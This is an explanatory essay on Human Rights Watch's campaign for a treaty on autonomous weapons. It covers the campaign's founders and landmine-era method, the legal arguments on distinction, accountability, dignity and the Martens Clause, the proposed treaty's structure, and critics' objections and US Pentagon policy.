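# Human Rights Watch's Arms Division and the campaign against killer robots

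## Who built the campaign, and by what method

Human Rights Watch (HRW), a New York organisation that investigates human rights abuses and violations of the laws of war, has worked since 2012 for a treaty against "killer robots", its name for weapons that would choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. HRW considers control meaningful when a person understands, decides on and can limit each use of force. Its Arms Division published the first major civil society report on the subject, co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and coordinated it until March 2021. There is still no treaty. HRW's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states supported negotiating binding rules by September 2026. The Geneva conference in November agreed only to two more years of work on an "instrument" that may or may not be legally binding.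 *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, summarises the result as 13 years of UN talks and no binding rules.

### The legal terms and the forum

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition is broader than the nickname "killer robots" suggests. *Killer Robots*, by Human Rights Watch, acknowledges that some such weapons have existed for years, though within narrow limits of place, duration and type. The worry is what will happen as those limits loosen. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, gave the practical reason in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026): the people using these weapons probably will not know who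 or what the weapons will hit, or when and where.

Two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, require attackers to use judgment. Under the rule of distinction, they must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An officer who sees an ammunition truck parked beside a clinic, for example, has to decide how much the truck matters that day, who is likely to be in the clinic, and whether waiting an hour would change the answer. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the assessments under both rules as qualitative and dependent on context, and much of the dispute is about whether anything other than a person can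 make them.

Governments have debated autonomous weapons mostly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties and attached protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can defeat a proposal. The same rule applies to drafting. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, had instructions to formulate the elements of an instrument "by consensus" (United Nations, 2025). Of the 76 states that wanted negotiations in September 2026, 70 were parties to the CCW, but the consensus rule prevents even this majority from outvoting the others. Procedural matters can stall too. In late 2024 Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, complained that the CCW "cannot even agree on its own Rules of Procedure".

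### A method learned on landmines

The Arms Division had experience with weapons treaties before it took up killer robots. According to Human Rights Watch's *Stephen Goose*, Steve Goose, the division's director from 2002 to 2024, had been centrally involved in four agreements: the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, the 2003 protocol on clearing explosive remnants of war, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. States made the two protocols inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They made the mine and cluster munition treaties outside it, after the CCW, which works by consensus, had delivered too little for the governments that wanted a ban.

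Campaigners took their method, which they call humanitarian disarmament, mainly from the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. It aims to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people, through treaties that civil society and willing states push for. Researchers first document the harm by visiting the places where a weapon fell, interviewing survivors, and publishing what they find, as HRW did with cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Lebanon and Georgia. Organisations then form a coalition around one demand, as they did in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which HRW co-founded, and in the Cluster Munition Coalition.

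The coalition next looks for governments prepared to lead, as Canada did on mines and Norway on cluster munitions. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the robots campaign for HRW, told the writers' group Collective 20 in a 2020 interview that the venue hardly mattered. Campaigners had seen talks held in a football stadium in Dublin and a conference hall in Oslo, and "you don't have to be at the UN in order to negotiate". She also said that such talks start from a prohibition, and that a state that wants to keep a particular system has to make the case for exempting it.

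The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The campaigners accept such absences and rely on stigma, expecting that if enough states treat a weapon as illegitimate, states outside the treaty will face diplomatic consequences for using or selling it. Someone must also check compliance once a treaty is in place, and for mines the campaigners did this themselves through Landmine Monitor, a reporting network that Goose created. Human Rights Watch describes it as the first sustained, coordinated effort by non-governmental organisations to monitor a disarmament or humanitarian law treaty.

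Wareham said in 2020 that the number of mine victims had fallen steadily since 1997, but more recent figures are worse. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Landmine Monitor's researchers counted at least 6,279 casualties from mines and explosive remnants in 2024, 90 percent of them civilians. Common Dreams described the toll as rising and named five states in the process of leaving the mine ban treaty: Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. All five border Russia, which never joined. The monitoring still works, but stigma seems to restrain members less when they feel threatened by a neighbour outside the treaty. A killer robots treaty without the major military powers could face the same problem.

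### A weapon without victims

In 2012 HRW could not start with field evidence, the first step of its method. There were no survivors to interview or fragments to collect, because it was writing about what its press release, carried by Common Dreams (2012), called "future weapons". It relied on legal forecasting instead. *Losing Humanity*, the 50-page report of November 2012, examined whether such weapons could ever comply with the laws of war. The ban on blinding lasers was a precedent for acting early. Wareham told Collective 20 that she still felt guilty about the hundreds of thousands of people whom mines had killed or hurt before 1997, and that with killer robots there was a chance to act before it was too late.

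Monitoring, the last step in the landmine campaign, came early in this one. HRW's *Stopping Killer Robots*, published in August 2020, surveyed each country's position when there was still no treaty to comply with. Engineers also had to do some of the persuading that survivors and deminers had done in the landmine campaign.

The campaign relied on forecasts, which are easier to dispute than casualty lists. The object of the ban was also harder to identify than a landmine, because autonomy depends on how a weapon works and how people use it. Wareham said in 2020 that the campaign was targeting the South Korean SGR-A1 sentry robot, Israel's Harpy and Harop loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit), and the drone swarms in which China and the United States were investing. It was not targeting existing systems such as Israel's Iron Dome or the American Phalanx,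 a gun that defends ships. The bare definition of an autonomous weapons system does not draw that line, so the campaign had to argue for it.

By 2026 the premise had changed. In its June briefing HRW listed Ukraine's Saker Scout, Russia's Zala Lancet and Israel's Harpy among autonomous weapons that use AI in critical functions, and the Red Cross said autonomous weapons already existed and were spreading fast. If those descriptions are right, it is becoming possible to take the old first step again and to test the forecasts.

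### Goose, Wareham and Docherty

Goose had been a US congressional staffer and a researcher at the Center for Defense Information before he joined HRW in 1993. He chaired the ICBL from 1997 until 2024. In 2012 and 2013 he was the division's public spokesman on killer robots.

Wareham also came from the mine campaign. A New Zealander, she worked as a parliamentary researcher in Wellington. In 1996 and 1997, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*, she assisted Jody Williams, the American coordinator of the ICBL, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization. Wareham then spent eight years at HRW, where she set up and coordinated Landmine Monitor, and two years at Oxfam New Zealand during the cluster munitions talks. In 2012 she moved back to the United States to take on the new campaign.

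Bonnie Docherty supplied much of the legal argument. She has worked on humanitarian disarmament since 2001 as a lawyer, field researcher and scholar, and her Human Rights Watch profile, *Bonnie Docherty*, lists reports on subjects from cluster bombs in Afghanistan to accountability for killer robots. She is senior arms advisor at HRW. At Harvard Law School, she directs the Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative and lectures in the International Human Rights Clinic, where law students work on live cases and reports under supervision. The clinic co-published *Losing Humanity*, and Docherty was lead author of a further joint report in 2025, which the clinic announced in *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. This arrangement gives HRW a steady supply of legal research. It also means that the academic case for a treaty and the campaign for one have, to a fair degree,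 the same author. That is no reason to discount the arguments, but the clinic and HRW are not independent sources of support for them.

Docherty still speaks for HRW. On 1 September 2026 she told the Geneva expert group that HRW welcomed the draft text's mix of prohibitions and regulations, according to the transcript in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

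### From a meeting in October 2012 to a launch in London

Killer robots had concerned the Arms Division for years, Wareham told Collective 20, but it lacked the time and money to work on them. In 2011 its staff watched developments "with growing horror" and decided they had to act. In October 2012 HRW invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss the problem. They agreed to set up a campaign for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons and for the principle of human control over the use of force. Wareham recalled in *Passing the Baton* that the campaign had no funds, staff, website or endorsers. Pundits mocked its name at once, but some officials, including serving officers, asked what had taken the campaigners so long.

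Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* describes a coalition "formed in October 2012 and publicly launched in 2013". The launch took place in London in April 2013. This is why HRW's pages give different founding years, with 2012 in the current biography of Goose and 2013 in an older one.

At the launch, Human Rights Watch (HRW) described itself as the campaign's "initial coordinator" and stressed that several members had been central to the bans on mines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The early steering committee combined groups experienced in weapons treaties (HRW, Mines Action Canada, the British group Article 36 and the Dutch peace organisation now called PAX) with newcomers such as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of roboticists, ethicists and lawyers. The committee made, and still makes, the campaign's decisions. By October 2018 it had grown to eleven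 organisations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018).

The Nobel Women's Initiative, which Williams had founded with other women laureates, also had a seat. Wareham called Williams "a key proponent of the campaign", and the two were still giving press conferences together at the UN in October 2019. Besides prestige, Williams brought the experience of coordinating a campaign that ended in a treaty within a few years, which was obviously useful to a coalition whose goal commentators called futile.

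### Researchers and technology companies

In July 2015 more than 1,000 AI experts signed an open letter that warned of an arms race in military AI and called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Wareham later called it "our 2015 letter", though the Future of Life Institute, a separate American non-profit, had organised it. Two years later dozens of AI and robotics experts wrote to the UN asking for a ban, according to Common Dreams. Through these letters, people who knew the technology at first hand backed the campaign's warnings, much as surgeons and deminers had done for the ICBL.

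Pressure on companies peaked in 2018. After journalists revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone video, some 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and several resigned. Google promised not to renew the contract and published principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. A public pledge that opened in July went further, committing signatories not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 200 companies and 3,000 individuals eventually signed it.

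These promises were voluntary, and companies could withdraw them. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept a narrower restriction in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons.

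A company that refuses to build killer robots can still have its model used to help choose targets. In the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Claude within Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help select munitions, according to HRW's June briefing. Software that proposes targets to people who then order the strike is not an autonomous weapons system, so HRW deals with it separately. HRW has joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

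### After the handover

Wareham stepped down as coordinator in March 2021 and returned to New Zealand, a move she had long planned but made sooner because of the pandemic. She stayed at HRW. The campaign, which has since shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots, had few employees of its own when she left. Its first full-time staff member had started only in June 2018, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Our team*. Mines Action Canada managed its money and personnel until 2025, when the campaign became an active Swiss association with an independent secretariat in Geneva, as Stop Killer Robots reported. Nicole van Rooijen, previously of the Red Cross, has been executive director since January 2025. HRW still has a seat on the steering committee, which now has twelve members.

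The coalition's aims have also changed since 2013, when it wanted a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban. It now wants a treaty "to prohibit and regulate", and it campaigns against automated harm in policing and border control as well as in war. Privacy International now sits on its steering committee. Wareham argued for a widening of this kind in 2020, when she said that discussing human control over force would not be enough without also discussing the "broader digital landscape".

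HRW merged the Arms Division into a new Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division in 2024. HRW's *Deputy Director, Arms*, a job advertisement from late 2025, describes arms work there as a programme that covers landmines, cluster munitions, explosive weapons and killer robots, and has seats on the coalitions' governing bodies. Goose became arms campaigns director in the merged division. HRW now lists Wareham as a former deputy director of the division. Her successor on arms is Verity Coyle, who came from Amnesty International and had worked on the robots campaign, according to HRW's *Verity Coyle*.

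The coalition grew from 140 member organisations in 2019 to 172, in 62 countries, when Wareham left. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 250 by January 2025, and in 2026 the total is above 300, in more than 75 countries. Wareham said in 2020 that the members ranged from Amnesty International to a single activist in Moscow, so these totals measure the coalition's breadth better than its strength.

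## Human Rights Watch's case for a treaty

HRW and the Harvard clinic first predicted that machines choosing their own targets would break the laws of war. They then argued that nobody could reliably be held responsible for the deaths, and that killing by machine wrongs the victim even when it breaks no other rule. The prediction depends on what the technology can do, and the argument about responsibility depends on how courts assign blame. The moral argument depends on neither, so targeting software could improve enough to refute the prediction without affecting the moral argument.

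### Reading intentions

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report, sorts robotic weapons by how much human involvement they require. A weapon with a human "in the loop" selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it acts with no human input. The report calls this last group "fully autonomous weapons", along with on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the override means little. An operator with two seconds to veto a strike, for example, supervises the weapon only nominally. The later demand for "meaningful" control starts from this point.

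HRW gave the example of a soldier who must tell a fearful civilian from a threatening enemy combatant. Suppose a man runs towards a checkpoint, shouting. Sensors can record his speed, his direction and whether he is carrying something, but he may be attacking or fleeing. A soldier judges from the man's voice, face and movements, and partly by imagining what a terrified person would do. HRW held that a robot could not do this because it could not identify with a human being, and that it would therefore fail to comply with the rule of distinction.

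Even when a machine correctly identifies a man as a fighter, firing may be unlawful if it would probably kill the families queuing behind him. Legality depends on what a reasonable military commander would do, and a small change in the facts can reverse the answer. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argued that it would be nearly impossible to program a machine for the infinite number of scenarios it might face.

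This point about programming has become less convincing, because a machine-learning system generalises from examples and does not need a rule for every situation. HRW adjusted its wording in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which says the systems "could not be pre-programmed or trained" for every situation. It also hedged its forecasts more. In 2012 it wrote that the machines "would be incapable" of meeting the legal standards. In 2025 it wrote of "serious doubts" and said that some of the shortcomings held "at least at this point". In an HRW press release the same spring, *UN* (2025), Wareham said that the systems would "invariably violate" both humanitarian and human rights law, which is a stronger claim than the report supports.

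Human Rights Watch also counted human emotion as a safeguard. Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that a robot would not shoot civilians out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch replied that a robot would not hold back out of compassion either, and that people are more reluctant to harm those they identify with. Soldiers may refuse a dictator's order to fire on their own people, or change sides, but a dictator with robots would not have to worry about that. This argument is stronger than the one about distinction because it does not depend on the machine making mistakes, and a weapon that follows orders more reliably is more useful to the dictator.

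### One unlawful killing, and who answers for it

Suppose a commander sends a fully autonomous weapon against an enemy column, but it attacks a farm truck and kills the family inside. Nobody intended or foresaw this. In *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch considered the people a prosecutor might charge or a relative might sue, and argued that each case would probably fail. It called this an accountability gap.

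The weapon itself cannot be guilty of a crime, because a crime requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine has no intentions. International criminal courts generally try only human beings, and punishing a machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer or learn from punishment.

The operator who launched the weapon is directly responsible only if he meant to commit a crime with it. HRW concluded that treating the weapon as the operator's tool instead of as a soldier under command would not make it easier to hold him responsible, because he would still be unlikely to have foreseen the attack on the truck.

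Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control, if they knew or had reason to know of the crimes. The doctrine requires an underlying crime, but a machine without a guilty mind has not committed one. Even if a court waived that requirement, the commander would have had no warning, could not have punished the weapon, and might have been unable to stop it if it acted too fast or had lost its communications link.

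A commander who learns of a first incident may then be on notice. HRW asked, but left open, whether that notice would cover only that one weapon or every weapon of the same model, and whether a failure to recognise civilians would also put the commander on notice of errors in judging proportionality. Until a court answered these questions, the weapon could repeat the act before anyone had a legal duty to intervene. When a human soldier commits an unexpected crime, the commander may also escape liability, but the soldier can stand trial.

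The programmer and the operator probably neither intended nor foresaw the killing, and each could blame the other. That leaves a civil suit, which HRW examined mainly under American law. A manufacturer is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. It is also immune for harm arising from combat. Even without these immunities, the victim's relatives would have to prove that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death would not prove this, because some incidental civilian deaths are lawful in war. Suing the US military would fail for similar reasons. HRW considered a no-fault fund like those for people injured by vaccines, but objected that a fund pays victims without blaming or deterring anyone.

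HRW's argument about criminal liability is more persuasive than its argument about civil liability, because autonomy removes the human perpetrator. HRW's main example of civil immunity is Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down. American courts barred claims against both the government and the maker of the air-defence weapon, even though the ship had a human crew. Relatives of people killed by ordinary weapons already face this gap in civil liability, so autonomy can hardly be its cause.

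Human Rights Watch also conceded that anyone who used such a weapon with criminal intent could be convicted, and that it would be relatively easy to hold the state that used it responsible. So the gap is limited to individuals' responsibility for harm they did not intend. In 2025 HRW added that operators may be unable to understand how an AI system reached its decision, which makes it even harder to show that they should have foreseen the result.

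### Policing, protest and dignity

In Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), the organisation took the argument beyond war. It expected police and security forces to acquire the weapons too, and in peacetime human rights law sets a stricter test. Lethal force must be necessary to protect life, must be the last resort, and must be proportionate to the threat. (Proportionality here limits how much force an officer may use against a danger, and is a different test from the one in the laws of war.)

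HRW argued that a machine would struggle with every part of this test. People who do not know how to behave in front of an armed robot may look threatening without meaning to. Police officers are supposed to try persuasion and negotiation first, and in 2014 HRW thought robots were unlikely to be able to do this. It repeated the claim in almost the same words in 2025, when it was much riskier because software could by then hold a conversation.

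The 2025 report covers six rights and principles. Human Rights Watch had covered life, remedy and dignity in 2014, and it added peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. Protests are a hard case for automated targeting because peaceful demonstrators may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point, and a few people may turn violent in an otherwise calm crowd. Human Rights Watch also feared that the mere possibility of such weapons would keep people at home. On privacy, it was concerned that developing and training AI-based weapons would probably require mass surveillance.

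HRW relied on evidence from civilian software to argue that autonomous weapons could discriminate against certain groups. In one study of three commercial systems, the error rate in identifying the gender of light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8 percent. For darker-skinned women, it was above 20 percent in one system and above 34 percent in the other two. These figures show that a product can reach the market with very uneven error rates. They do not measure how a weapon would perform, and better training data might reduce the difference. In HRW's other example, the errors would affect men, because a system trained on military records, in which most combatants are men, might mistake male civilians for fighters.

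Human Rights Watch argued that the accountability gap itself breaches human rights law, because the right to a remedy requires states to prosecute the gravest violations and provide reparations. It also argued from dignity. Everyone has inherent worth, it reasoned, so whoever takes a life must understand what that life is worth. A machine cannot understand this, and it selects its victims by reducing them to data points. Human Rights Watch stated that this objection would remain even if the systems made no errors. The objection covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so it still applies when the weapons are used only where there are no civilians.

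Anyone who judges weapons only by how many people they kill will reject HRW's premise that the process of killing also matters. Another objection is that human soldiers, too, kill without respect for their victims. HRW accepted that they do, "sometimes egregiously", but replied that people can uphold the rights of others and face the consequences when they fail, whereas machines will never be able to do either.

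### The Martens Clause and public conscience

HRW sought a legal basis for its moral objection in the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Where no specific rule exists, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". It has since appeared in the Geneva Conventions and in most treaties that prohibit weapons.

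Human Rights Watch (2018) acknowledged in *Heed the Call* that lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On the narrowest reading, it only confirms that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies. On the broadest, humanity and public conscience are independent legal standards, and a weapon that violates either is already unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position and used these principles to interpret other rules in cases of doubt. The United States told a CCW meeting in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon.

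In 2012 HRW wrote as if the broad reading of the Martens Clause were settled. By 2018 it claimed only that states must at least consider the clause's two standards, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. It also treated the clause as a reason to make new law. The ban on blinding lasers was a good precedent because its supporters had called the weapons abhorrent to the conscience of humanity, and the European Parliament had cited the clause almost word for word.

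The "humanity" half of the argument repeats the points about compassion and dignity. The "public conscience" half depends on what people think, so HRW cited polls as evidence. The table also includes the Ipsos survey of December 2018, which came after the report.

| Poll | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | Americans | 55% opposed the "trend toward using" the weapons; 73% of active-duty military personnel did |
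| Open Robotics Initiative, 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | 56% opposed development and use |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | 56% opposed use |
| Belgian national survey, July 2018 | About 1,000 people | 60% wanted Belgium to support efforts for a ban; 23% disagreed |
| Ipsos, December 2018 | People in 26 countries | 61% opposed |

Opposition stayed at about that level. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), more than three in five people were opposed in both Ipsos surveys released in 2019 and 2020.

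Human Rights Watch itself warned that the form of a question can influence the answers, and that answers do not necessarily reflect moral thought. The 2017 Ipsos question mentioned that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of the weapons, which may have made some respondents wary. But a single loaded phrase is unlikely to explain the results, since they still fell between 55 and 61 percent when Carpenter asked about a trend and the Belgian pollsters asked about foreign policy.

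The polls are much weaker evidence of why people object. None of the question wordings that HRW quoted included the assumption that the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, so the polls cannot show how many people would still object if it did. HRW broke down respondents' reasons only for the Open Robotics poll, in which 34 percent of all respondents were opposed because they thought humans should always make life-and-death decisions. That result is the closest these polls come to measuring conscience, but the sample averaged about 20 people per country.

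HRW gave more weight to people who had thought about the question at length. Besides the AI researchers, more than 160 religious leaders and more than 20 Nobel peace laureates had called for a ban, and in 2014 the Canadian manufacturer Clearpath Robotics became the first company to publicly refuse to build the weapons. Signatures show how strongly the signatories feel, but they are weak evidence of how many of their colleagues agree.

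By 2018, 26 governments supported a pre-emptive ban. HRW found much wider support by also counting states that wanted to preserve human control, arguing that requiring control is effectively the same as prohibiting weapons without it. That reasoning holds only if those states meant roughly the same thing by "control" as HRW did, and HRW admitted that the term still needed a definition.

### From a ban to a treaty with three parts

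HRW's recommendation that states prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons barely changed from 2012 to 2018. It explicitly opposed allowing them under restrictions. Before the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, defenders of those weapons had said that armies could lawfully fire them at an isolated military target in the desert. Even generally responsible armies then used them widely in populated areas. HRW expected that armies would likewise use fully autonomous weapons more widely, even if they promised to use them only in special cases.

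HRW could restate its demand because it equated requiring human control with banning weapons that lack it. In October 2018, *Banning 'Killer Robots'* (Docherty, 2018) backed talks on an instrument that would *require* meaningful human control. The campaign published its own treaty elements in November 2019. HRW and the clinic followed with a paper in June 2020 and a fuller report that October, *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (Human Rights Watch, 2020). The clinic's announcement, *Shared Concerns, Desire for Human Control Should Spur Regulation* (International Human Rights Clinic, 2020), still referred to a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, but one with positive obligations as well as prohibitions.

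The version of the treaty that Human Rights Watch set out in 2025 would cover every system that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data, in both peace and war. It would begin with a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. HRW tied this duty to conduct rather than to a type of weapon so that it would still apply to unforeseen technology.

The treaty would then prohibit outright any system that operates without meaningful human control and any system that targets people. The ban on targeting people follows from the dignity argument. A machine can find a person only through a proxy such as weight, heat or sound, which HRW calls "digital dehumanization". The idea was familiar to veterans of the mine campaign because an anti-personnel landmine goes off under a person's weight.

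All other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to positive obligations that keep them under control. These would presumably include Iron Dome and Phalanx, which fire at incoming munitions. The new demand therefore covers more than the old one but is no longer a simple ban. It also brings back a problem HRW raised in 2015. If a weapon is lawful over a small area for an hour, an army under pressure may use it over a large area for a day. The general duty would make that unlawful but not impossible, and HRW once thought this was reason enough to keep such weapons out of arsenals altogether.

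### What makes control meaningful

The proposed treaty depends on the phrase "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) uses "control" because the word is common in international law and is stronger and broader than "intervention" or "judgment", which a few states preferred. "Meaningful" excludes superficial control, and the campaign thought it depended less on context or outcome than "appropriate" or "effective".

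Human Rights Watch divides the concept into three overlapping sets of components. A loitering munition that hunts for air-defence radars can illustrate them:

- **Decision-making:** the operator has to understand how the system works, including what it will take for a radar.
- **Technological:** the munition has to behave predictably and reliably, and the operator has to be able to intervene, for example by calling it off.
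- **Operational:** the operator confines it to a certain area, a certain period and certain types of target.

HRW sets no minimum for any of these and does not say how far one can make up for another. Negotiators would have to decide, for example, whether a strict limit of one hour over open sea compensates for a munition that nobody can recall. A state could accept the phrase but interpret it as requiring very little.

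### How the Red Cross position differs

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supports a similar treaty. In its June 2026 paper, it proposes prohibiting the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable and restricting the rest, and states that it does not seek to ban them all. Like HRW, it would prohibit systems that target people directly.

For the other prohibition, the ICRC would ban unpredictable weapons, while HRW would ban weapons without meaningful human control. HRW treats predictability as only one component of control, so its ban could also cover a weapon that behaves predictably but that its operator does not understand or cannot stop. The ICRC's test is narrower and probably easier to apply. The ICRC also proposes no counterpart to HRW's general duty, because it expects the prohibitions and restrictions together to keep operators in control. The two organisations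 differ less in principle than their drafting suggests, as HRW's 2018 report quotes the ICRC's view that a weapon beyond human control "would be unlawful by its very nature".

HRW and the ICRC largely agree on how to regulate weapons that would stay legal. The ICRC would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use, and these limits closely match HRW's operational components.

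HRW and the ICRC differ most on where the rules would apply. The ICRC defines an unacceptable weapon by the risk that it will violate international humanitarian law, and it wants a new protocol to the CCW, where talks have concentrated on armed conflict. HRW wants the treaty to bind police forces as well, and wants states to negotiate it in a forum that can make decisions by vote. If a protocol covered only armed conflict, general human rights law would be the only limit on police use of a weapon that the country's army had given up.

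## The case against a ban, and the replies

Most of the scholars who oppose a ban agree with Human Rights Watch that autonomous weapons must obey the laws of war. Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer who sometimes wrote with Jeffrey Thurnher, thinks existing law can ensure this without a new treaty. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks the machines might spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expect any ban to fail. *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, quotes all of them and replies to 12 of the critics' claims. Its 49-page sequel, *Making the Case* (Human Rights Watch, 2016), contains 16 rebuttals.

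### Compliance with the law

Schmitt bases his argument on the law of weapons, under which a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody could use it lawfully, for example because nobody can aim it at a military target. The lawfulness of any other weapon depends on how people use it. Schmitt pointed out that not "every battlespace contains civilians". An autonomous weapon hunting warships in an empty stretch of ocean endangers no civilians, even if it identifies targets poorly. An operator who knowingly sends the same weapon into a town where it cannot tell fighters from residents commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Since the law already prohibits such attacks, on this view a ban would mainly forbid lawful uses.

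Schmitt admitted that proportionality was a harder problem for his position. He thought software could estimate the likely harm to civilians, but he doubted that a machine could soon judge the military advantage of a strike. He and Thurnher therefore left that judgment to people, who could make it before launch. A commander might decide how much civilian harm a target would justify, and send the weapon only if the expected harm was below that level.

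Human Rights Watch replied that deciding to launch is not the same as deciding to attack. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to find an armoured column, and an hour later a bus full of evacuees pulls up beside the column. The commander's judgement no longer fits the situation. This problem grows with the delay. A gun crew cannot recall a shell either, but a shell lands too soon for much to change, whereas a weapon like this may search for hours. HRW's later proposals to limit how long and how widely a weapon may search fit this reply better than the total ban it was defending in 2014.

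Arkin's argument requires robots to be better than people who are frightened, angry or hungry, but not perfect. A robot can combine more information before firing than a person could in the same time. It also has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target. Anderson and Waxman added that more automated weapons might identify targets better and use less force.

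HRW granted that this had "some merit" but answered that emotions also restrain soldiers. Part of its evidence came from S.L.A. Marshall, an American general who reported that usually only 15 to 20 percent of US troops in the Second World War fired at the enemy. Since the 1980s, historians have questioned whether Marshall ever collected figures to support this. Even if he did, the figures would only cover firing at enemy soldiers, and HRW could say only that it was "reasonable to assume" soldiers are more reluctant to kill civilians. This is a weak basis for rejecting Arkin's argument. HRW's moral objection is stronger because it would still apply if Arkin were right.

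A fair test of Arkin's claim would put soldiers and machines through the same scenarios, against opponents trying to fool both, and count the wrongful attacks. Someone other than the manufacturer would have to run it and publish the results. Such a test could settle much of the argument about distinction. It would be less useful for proportionality, because experienced commanders disagree about many cases, so there would often be no agreed answer to score the machine against.

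### Answering for the machine

Critics of a ban deny that there is an accountability gap. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a person still decides "how to program the system and when to launch it". A programmer who builds a weapon to commit war crimes is guilty of them, and so is a commander who uses it when he knew or should have known its purpose. HRW concedes this, so the disagreement is over attacks that nobody intended or foresaw.

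Critics of a ban can compare an autonomous weapon's mistake to a guided bomb going astray because a fin jams. Nobody has committed a crime in that case, and few people think this makes the law of war defective. HRW replies that the weapon's mistake is more than a malfunction, because it may have fired at someone any reasonable soldier would have recognised as a civilian. Had a soldier done that, there would at least have been a person to investigate. Both comparisons have some merit, but neither fits very well when a weapon misreads a scene while working exactly as its makers built it.

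US policy leans towards the critics of a ban. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012, two days after HRW published *Losing Humanity*. One of the directive's aims is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It requires anyone proposing such a weapon to pass a demanding review by senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are.

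In 2014 HRW nevertheless described the directive as a "de facto moratorium" lasting up to ten years. That overstated the restriction, because officials could approve a weapon at any time. The description also suited HRW's argument that governments were already holding back.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), the text grew from 15 pages to 24, with new ethical principles for AI and a flowchart of the review. It still banned no weapons. A defence official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, called the update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed. It said the directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an "inadequate response" to the ethical,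 legal and accountability problems.

Much depends here on the word "appropriate", which the Pentagon has never defined closely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. This is reasonable as advice to a commander, but it also makes it difficult to show afterwards that one exercised too little judgment.

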